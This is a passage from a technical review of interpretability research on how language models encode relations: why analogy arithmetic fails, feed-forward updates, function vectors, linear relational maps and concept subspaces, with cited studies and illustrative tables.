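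Spelling can't account for this. "Walk" has the same letters as a noun and as a verb, so information about them belongs to the item part and drops out of the offset. Capitalisation could have a small effect, because the team counted "Walk" at the start of a sentence together with "walk", and Pythia gives the two different tokens. If some words start sentences more often as verbs than as nouns, a trace of capitalisation would enter their interactions. BabyLM, whose tokenizer ignores capitals, has a smaller interaction, but it is still larger than the class part for nouns and verbs. The difference between the models may also arise because Pythia trained on far more text.

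Dominant entries are not the cause either. Houghton and colleagues divided each entry by its standard deviation before the analysis and repeated the part-of-speech measurements without this step. The interaction's share changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The class share of Pythia 1.4B was higher without the rescaling, 12.4% instead of 8.6%, which would raise the implied cosine from 0.26 to 0.34. Standardising will therefore not necessarily improve an analogy, because a large entry may carry part of the relation being tested.

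### Where the interaction comes from

In the embedding layer, the interaction made up less than 1% of the structure in every model, as expected, because a token has the same embedding whether it is a noun or a verb. By the last layer, the interaction had grown to between 4.6% and 24.5%. The class part also grew as the models incorporated more of the preceding text.

The growth could mean that the interaction only reflects differences in context. Nouns often follow "the" and verbs often follow "to", and these differences could vary from word to word. To test this, the team trained a linear map, on words other than those under study, to predict the state at each word from the state just before it. The predictions explained 8 to 21% of the interaction at the last layer. A small neural network predicted the states better than the linear map but barely changed this figure. Most of the interaction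 therefore seems to arise when the model combines the word with its context.

Houghton and colleagues also tested whether the interaction carries information about class. They removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, then trained a probe to tell the noun uses of a single word from its verb uses. Because the probe compared uses of the same word, it could not rely on the item part. Accuracy was 94% for Pythia 1.4B and 90% for the largest BabyLM model, against about 50% with shuffled labels. When the probe had to tell subjects from objects, accuracy was 84% and 80%. Part of what makes "walk" a verb is therefore specific to "walk", although the probe may also have used the sentence context that each state includes.

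Some interaction may be unavoidable in this kind of network. The team also trained small networks on artificial languages in which word and class combined by simple addition. Networks with a nonlinear step still developed a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Purely linear networks can't develop one. But the interaction's median share was only 0.6% in the widest networks, so this effect doesn't explain the 25% in Pythia.

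The result has two main limits as an explanation for failed analogies. The item part mixes spelling with meaning, and the study doesn't separate them, so it doesn't show how much of a state encodes letters. The study also covers only relations of part of speech and grammatical role, in models much smaller than Llama-2-7b.

Pairs of countries and capitals are a harder case because "Greece" and "Athens" are different words. The same equation applies if the item is a place and the two classes are country and capital, and the failure of the parallelogram again comes entirely from the interaction term. But that term now mixes differences in spelling with word-specific meaning.

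### Measurements that would separate the causes

The easiest test is to repeat the capital-city questions on Llama-2-7b with standardised and whitened states, using the same layers, candidates and distance measure as for the concept lens. If standardising alone raised accuracy from 47% to nearly 80%, little would remain for spelling to explain. If the lens kept its advantage on standardised states, the scale of a few entries could not be the main cause.

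The averages and covariances would have to come from thousands of other words placed after the same phrase. Whitening based only on the 46 countries and capitals would generally make every pair of them equally far apart, because there are far fewer points (46) than dimensions (4,096). The squared distance from q to b* would then be twice the squared distance from q to b, and the test would return an operand every time.

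Researchers could also check how much of the error comes from a few entries, since the squared distance from q to b* is a sum over all 4,096. If five entries supplied half of that sum on the questions that fail, and deleting them corrected the answers, that would point to dominant dimensions. If the sum were spread evenly over the entries, spelling and word-specific meaning would remain as candidates.

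Words like "walk" and "run" can separate those two, since they are spelled the same as nouns and as verbs. If spelling were the main obstacle, noun-to-verb analogies between such words should succeed on raw states. The shares that Houghton and colleagues measured imply that these analogies would mostly fail in Pythia and BabyLM, and nobody seems to have tried them in Llama-2-7b. If the concept lens raised the class share relative to the interaction for these words, it would have a benefit other than removing spelling information.

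For capitals, researchers need to divide the interaction into a part related to spelling and a part related to usage. With a longer list of countries, they could predict each place's interaction from its spelling, for example its first letters and number of tokens, and separately from its word2vec vectors, which are learned without spelling information. Spelling and usage are correlated in English, so the comparison should count only what each set of predictors adds to the other, and should test them on places held out from fitting. Researchers could then subtract each predicted part from the raw states and rerun the analogies to measure how many errors that part causes.

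## How language models compute relations themselves

Researchers can look for the capital of China by taking vectors from a language model, subtracting Greece from Athens and adding China. The model can name the capital without doing this calculation, so a wrong result shows only that the extracted vectors lack equal offsets. The model could still use a simple linear rule to predict the next word. Several teams have looked for such rules and found them for some relations, including capitals.

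### An update that turns Poland into Warsaw

A transformer layer adds to a hidden state instead of replacing it. From a state h, the layer computes

h + a + m

where a is the combined output of the attention heads and m is the output of the multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that for some relations a key step is just the addition of a suitable vector, typically m. They studied models with between 124 million and 176 billion parameters on tasks such as naming capitals, changing words to upper case and putting verbs in the past tense.

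In GPT2-Medium, feed-forward networks in the later layers produce a vector that shifts the model's prediction from a country to its capital. In a direct test, adding this vector to the state for "Poland" made the model write "Warsaw".

This resembles adding Athens - Greece, but it is easier because the update only has to change which token scores highest. If an update u reaches the final state unchanged, it adds u · γ(y) to the score of token y, where γ(y) is that token's vector. The scores below are invented.

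| Candidate | Score before | Change from u | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland | 10 | -2 | 8 |
| Warsaw | 7 | +3 | 10 |
| China | 4 | -2 | 2 |
| Beijing | 2 | +3 | 5 |

The update u raises the scores of all capitals equally and lowers those of all countries equally, so it contains nothing specific to Poland. Warsaw scores higher than Beijing because it already did in the state h, before the update. Analogy arithmetic requires the sum h + u to lie near the model's state for the word "Warsaw", but the update can succeed without this. Information about spelling matters here only if it changes the ranking of the tokens. A successful update is therefore good evidence of a direction for capitals, but weaker evidence that the offsets between countries and their capitals are equal.

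Feucht and colleagues suggest that these updates may be the same vectors as Athens - Greece after the concept lens is applied. This is still a conjecture because the two results come from different models. Merullo and colleagues also found that the additive mechanism appears only in tasks that require facts learned in training, not when the model can retrieve the answer from the prompt. This makes the match less obvious, since the concept lens consists of heads chosen for copying words from the prompt. Researchers could test the conjecture by extracting both vectors from one model, comparing their directions and checking whether the filtered offset also turns "Poland" into "Warsaw".

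### Function vectors

A model can also infer a relation from examples. Given "wet → dry, tall → short, early →", it should continue with "late". Todd, Li and colleagues found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector.

Researchers find these heads by patching, as they do concept heads. They average each head's output at the last token over many consistent prompts. They then insert that average into a run on a corrupted prompt, such as "lamp → dry, spoon → short, early →", and measure how much it raises the probability of "late". The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

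Adding this vector at the last token of a new prompt can make the model perform the task without examples, even in ordinary text. However, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors transferred tasks in Qwen3 models, but in Gemma 3 they have so far not transferred tasks to prompts without examples.

A function vector v differs from an offset in how it leads to an answer:

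- analogy arithmetic: find the word whose state is nearest to h_b + (h_a* - h_a)
- function vector: read the next token from F(h + v)

Here h_b is the state of the word b, h is the state at the last token of the prompt, and F is the rest of the model's computation. The function vector is an average over many prompts, so it contains less information specific to any one example than the offset of a single pair does.

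More importantly, h + v is only an input to further computation, so F can turn the same v into a different change for each word. A function vector can therefore work for opposites, which no constant offset can represent.

Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often encode which words are possible outputs, but that they also contain other information, since the possible outputs alone were not enough to reconstruct them. They could also add some function vectors together to trigger a new task that combined the original ones.

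### Replacing the offset with a matrix

The work on linear relational maps asks whether a simple formula can replace most of the computation from subject to object. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, proposed this approach. In "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", the subject is Miles Davis and the object is the trumpet. Let s be the hidden state at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and let F(s) be the final-layer state from which the model predicts the object. For subjects close to some known subject s_i,

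F(s) ≈ F(s_i) + J_i (s - s_i)

The matrix J_i, called the Jacobian, records how much each entry of the output changes when an entry of the input changes slightly. Averaging over several known subjects gives the linear relational map

o ≈ βWs + b

where o is the object state, W is the average Jacobian, b is a constant vector and β is a scaling factor. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain why β is necessary. Without it, the average output for the known subjects dominates, and the map returns much the same object for every subject.

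If β is 1 and W leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes s + b, which adds a constant offset b to s. A linear relational map can therefore express every relation that an offset can, as well as some that no offset can. In the invented example below, the first number indicates a word's topic and the second indicates which end of the scale the word names. The matrix keeps the first number and reverses the sign of the second.

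| Word | State | Correct answer | Adding cold - hot | Multiplying by the matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hot | (3, 1) | cold (3, -1) | (3, -1) | (3, -1) |
| cold | (3, -1) | hot (3, 1) | (3, -3) | (3, 1) |
| big | (5, 1) | small (5, -1) | (5, -1) | (5, -1) |
| small | (5, -1) | big (5, 1) | (5, -3) | (5, 1) |

Unlike the offset, which works in only one direction, the matrix works in both. It can also zero out the number that distinguishes Fresno from Los Angeles, or rotate the circle of months to represent "next month".

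A matrix can also zero out a number that represents a word's first letter. Linear relational maps can therefore filter out spelling, so a map can succeed whether or not spelling interferes with the raw offsets.

The usual measure of success is faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the map and the full model rank the same token first. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model, Rohweder and colleagues measured 87.5% for a country's capital but only 7.5% for a person's father. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the team chose the layer and β using the same subjects on which it measured faithfulness.

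The computation that leads from a country to its capital can be close to linear, which is a weaker property than being a constant offset. A linear map for vectors of 4,096 entries contains about 16.8 million numbers, compared with 4,096 for an offset. However, the map's numbers come from the model's own derivatives rather than from fitting the map to a list of correct answers.

### The matrix and the constant in word forms

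In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) examined which part of the map matters for different relations. They turned the BATS word pairs into prompts with eight examples, built maps from the middle layers of GPT-J to its last layer, and compared the full map with the matrix alone.

| Relations | Matrix and constant | Matrix alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
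| Word forms (14 relations) | 95% | 90% |
| Other relations | 61% | 40% |

Two other methods were purely additive. One added the constant b to the subject's state, and the other added the average difference between object and subject states. Neither could reproduce the word forms. These methods did better on relations where the matrix alone performed much worse than the full map.

Llama-7b showed a similar contrast in other languages. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, faithfulness was 56% for the matrix alone and 68% for the full map. For the colours of things, it was 19% for the matrix alone, 45% for adding the constant to the subject's state, and 70% for the full map. Xia and Kalita conclude that models encode word forms mainly by multiplication, and that addition matters more for some other relations.

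This need not contradict the word2vec results, where inflections had the most consistent offsets of any type of relation. Analogy arithmetic compares states from one layer, while the additive methods here start from a middle-layer state and must produce a last-layer state. If the model represents the same information along different directions in those layers, translating between them requires a matrix, even when "student" and "students" differ by a constant offset within each layer.

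The matrix alone can also hide an additive part. Suppose every subject's state contains the same vector c, so that s = c + x. Then

Ws = Wc + Wx

and Wc is the same for every subject, just like a constant. Transformer states often do share a long common vector, so the 90% doesn't show that addition is unimportant for word forms.

Word forms may also have an advantage because many superlatives begin with the same token as the plain adjective. A map that copies this token could appear to produce the superlative. Xia and Kalita checked for this and found that their matrix consistently ranked the correct forms above bare stems, so copying is not the whole explanation.

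### Maps that extract general properties

A map can give correct answers without representing the specific relation it is named after. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each map to the subjects of every other relation. They used the 47 relations from the original work and scored the maps against the true objects, not the model's own predictions.

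Most maps worked best on their own relation, but several also scored above 0.7 on another. The maps for the genders associated with occupations, with university degrees and with personal characteristics overlapped in this way. In a larger set of 79 relations, the country a capital city belongs to and the country a food comes from behaved like one property, which the team calls "country-of-X". The team thinks the maps mostly extract such general properties.

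The overlap makes the maps highly compressible. The 47 matrices for GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers, but a shared model trained by Christ and colleagues answered more accurately with fewer than a million. Much of that accuracy came from subjects in its training data. For unseen subjects in the larger set, its average score was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always guessing a relation's most common answer.

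Words can share general properties and still form parallelograms of meaning. If "China" and "Beijing" both contain a vector for things Chinese, subtracting one word from the other cancels that vector and leaves the difference between a country and a capital. A map can extract the shared vector and ignore everything else in the state, which raw arithmetic can't do. A faithful map therefore gives little information about how large the word-specific component is.

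A relation can even be perfectly linear in this sense without having a constant offset. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) proved that a one-layer transformer that memorises random facts can store each subject as a set of blocks, one for each relation, each holding the code for one answer. The multilayer perceptron then selects the block for the queried relation.

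For any single relation, picking out one block is a linear operation. But because the facts are random, there is no reason to expect the differences between subjects and their answers to agree across pairs, and analogy arithmetic would fail. No spelling is involved. When the subjects' vectors were replaced to represent new facts, the same perceptron could still select the right answers, which suggests that it had learned a general method of selection. Real facts are not random, so the model shows what is possible rather than what happens in Llama-2-7b.

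### Which relations decode linearly

Rohweder and colleagues asked whether the wide variation in faithfulness comes from the relations or from how models represent their subjects. They built an "entity lens" that receives no information about the relation. It uses average Jacobians from the prompt "{} is known for", filled in with subjects of the same type, such as other countries. For each subject, they checked how highly the lens ranked the model's answer when asked about the relation.

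Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this ranking predicted the faithfulness of the maps well (Spearman correlation 0.74). The correlation was positive in all seven models tested but was as low as 0.43 in GPT-J. How often the subject and object appeared together in OLMo's training text was a weaker predictor, at 0.46. A relation thus tends to decode linearly when the subject strongly suggests the answer. Capitals are an example, since a text about France is likely to mention Paris.

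The lens's predictions were less accurate when the number of possible answers was very small or very large. Maps for the gender of a name were more faithful than predicted, probably because there are only two possible answers. Maps for fathers, mothers and company heads were less faithful than predicted because almost every subject has a different answer.

Another experiment separated the two parts of the map by combining the constant b from one relation with the subject part, βWs, from a related one. For capitals and largest cities, it used 22 countries where the two differ. The table gives the number of correct answers.

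| Constant taken from | Subjects | With its own subject part | With the related relation's subject part | Constant alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital city | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Athlete's position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Athlete's sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

Combining the constant for capitals with the subject part for largest cities still gave 12 capitals. For these relations, the constant largely determines which relation the map computes, and the subject part supplies information about the country or athlete. This fits the idea that adding a vector can switch a model to a different relation, as with function vectors and the updates in GPT2-Medium. The support is limited because the test covers only two pairs of relations, and the relations in each pair may have similar subject parts because they are closely related. The map also gave only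 12 of the 22 capitals, although the full model gave them all.

Some high faithfulness scores are less meaningful than they look, because faithfulness measures only the first token of an answer. When OLMo was asked where a person studied, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that always produces "University" would be scored as correct for all 54 without identifying any of the universities. In 6 of the 47 relations, more than a quarter of the distinct answers share their first token with another answer. The share is highest, at 61%, for the relation between a person and their mother.

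Ambiguous names cause other errors. For Rolf Thommessen, an actor in the dataset, the lens ranked a fragment of "whistleblowing" first, probably because the law firm Thommessen is known for its work in that area. For a star named "rho01 Cnc", the lens produced words about computer-controlled machining. The last few tokens of a name seem to have the most influence on which entity the model represents.

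This is an effect of written form, but not surface-form interference, because the state holds the meaning of the wrong entity.

### Function vectors that change with the prompt

Experiments that change how a prompt presents a relation parallel the interference hypothesis more closely. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compares function vectors for seven relations, including opposites, synonyms and plurals, in two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models. Each relation appeared in open-ended English questions, open-ended questions in another language, and English multiple-choice questions.

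Function vectors from open-ended questions were almost at right angles to those from multiple-choice questions about the same relation. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from questions with the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, so the format affected a vector's direction more than the relation did.

The researchers then selected heads by a different criterion. For each head, they measured the similarity of its outputs for every pair of prompts. They kept the heads whose outputs were most alike when two prompts had the same relation, whatever their format. The sum of these heads' outputs is what they call a concept vector. (In this case, "concept" means a relation such as "opposite", whereas the concept heads in the concept lens copy the meanings of words.)

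The two criteria picked almost entirely different heads, with no overlap between their top fives in any model. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation but still contained some information about format, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 between vectors from the same type of question.

The team compared their effects using prompts that mixed examples of another relation, such as opposites, with examples of translation into French. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B initially favoured a French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The next table shows the changes, in percentage points, after they added a vector for "opposite".

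| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" probably begin the French words "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts favoured an opposite in French. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly favoured the bracket that starts an answer. The concept vector favoured "sweet" each time.

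Concept vectors were usually weaker when the format stayed the same, and they had very little effect on prompts without examples. So the heads that represent a relation most abstractly may not be the ones that make the model apply it. Opiełka and colleagues leave open whether the two sets of heads work together or independently.

### Removing differences in format by projection

In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separated relation from format by keeping only some directions of the hidden state. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 examples from 34 relations, such as country to capital, and recorded the layer 30 hidden states at the last token. They looked for the directions in these states that varied most closely with the correct answers. About 70 of the 4,096 dimensions captured 98% of this shared variation.

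These directions also affected the model's answers. The model answered correctly 40.0% of the time with inconsistent examples and 66.0% of the time with consistent ones. Copying 73 dimensions from the consistent run into the inconsistent one raised accuracy to 60.5%, which closed 78.8% of the gap. Copying the other 4,023 dimensions had no effect.

To test the influence of format, the team wrote prompts for five relations as symbols, full sentences, and questions and answers. For each prompt, they subtracted the model's state without examples from its state with examples. They then used the silhouette score to measure how clearly the resulting vectors formed groups. The score is close to 1 when vectors are much nearer to their own group than to others, and about 0 when the groups overlap.

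| Part of the state | Grouping by relation | Grouping by format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All dimensions | 0.112 | 0.129 |
| Selected dimensions | 0.411 | -0.007 |
| Remaining dimensions | 0.022 | 0.173 |

In the full state, the vectors grouped slightly more clearly by format than by relation. Projecting them onto the selected dimensions removed the grouping by format and made the relations much easier to tell apart.

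However, the method for finding these dimensions uses the correct answers. One version uses the output vectors of the answers' first tokens. Directions that predict "Paris" or "French" are bound to favour the relation over the layout of the prompt, so the result is less surprising than if the dimensions had been found without the answers. The silhouette comparison also lacks a random subspace of the same size as a baseline. In a separate test, copying the selected dimensions made the model switch to another relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for random dimensions.

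### Why prompt format is not spelling

These experiments make the interference hypothesis more plausible. They show that one vector can mix abstract and superficial information, that this mixture can hide a similarity between two vectors, and that choosing suitable heads or directions can reveal the similarity. Feucht and colleagues propose the same kind of separation when they use concept heads to bring out the meanings of words.

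When every word follows the same phrase, the prompt's format affects all the word vectors in mostly the same way, so its effect largely cancels in the analogy arithmetic, but the effect of spelling does not. The format experiments found large differences because they compared vectors across formats, which the capital-city test never does.

Format also helps the model predict the next token. That token should be a bracket after a multiple-choice question and a French word after a French prompt, so it is useful for function vectors to include format information. The spelling of "Athens" doesn't help in the same way to predict the token after "She travelled to Athens". The strength of format information at the end of a prompt therefore doesn't reliably indicate the strength of spelling information at the end of a word.

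Showing a direct link would require changing the written form of just one word in an analogy, as in Greece : ATHENS :: China : Beijing. If all four words were in capitals, any vector that capitals add to every word would cancel, as a shared format does. With only one word in capitals, that vector would remain in q. If the model still recognises "ATHENS" as the city, researchers could fit a subspace to other place names written both ways and check whether projecting onto it restores the answer.
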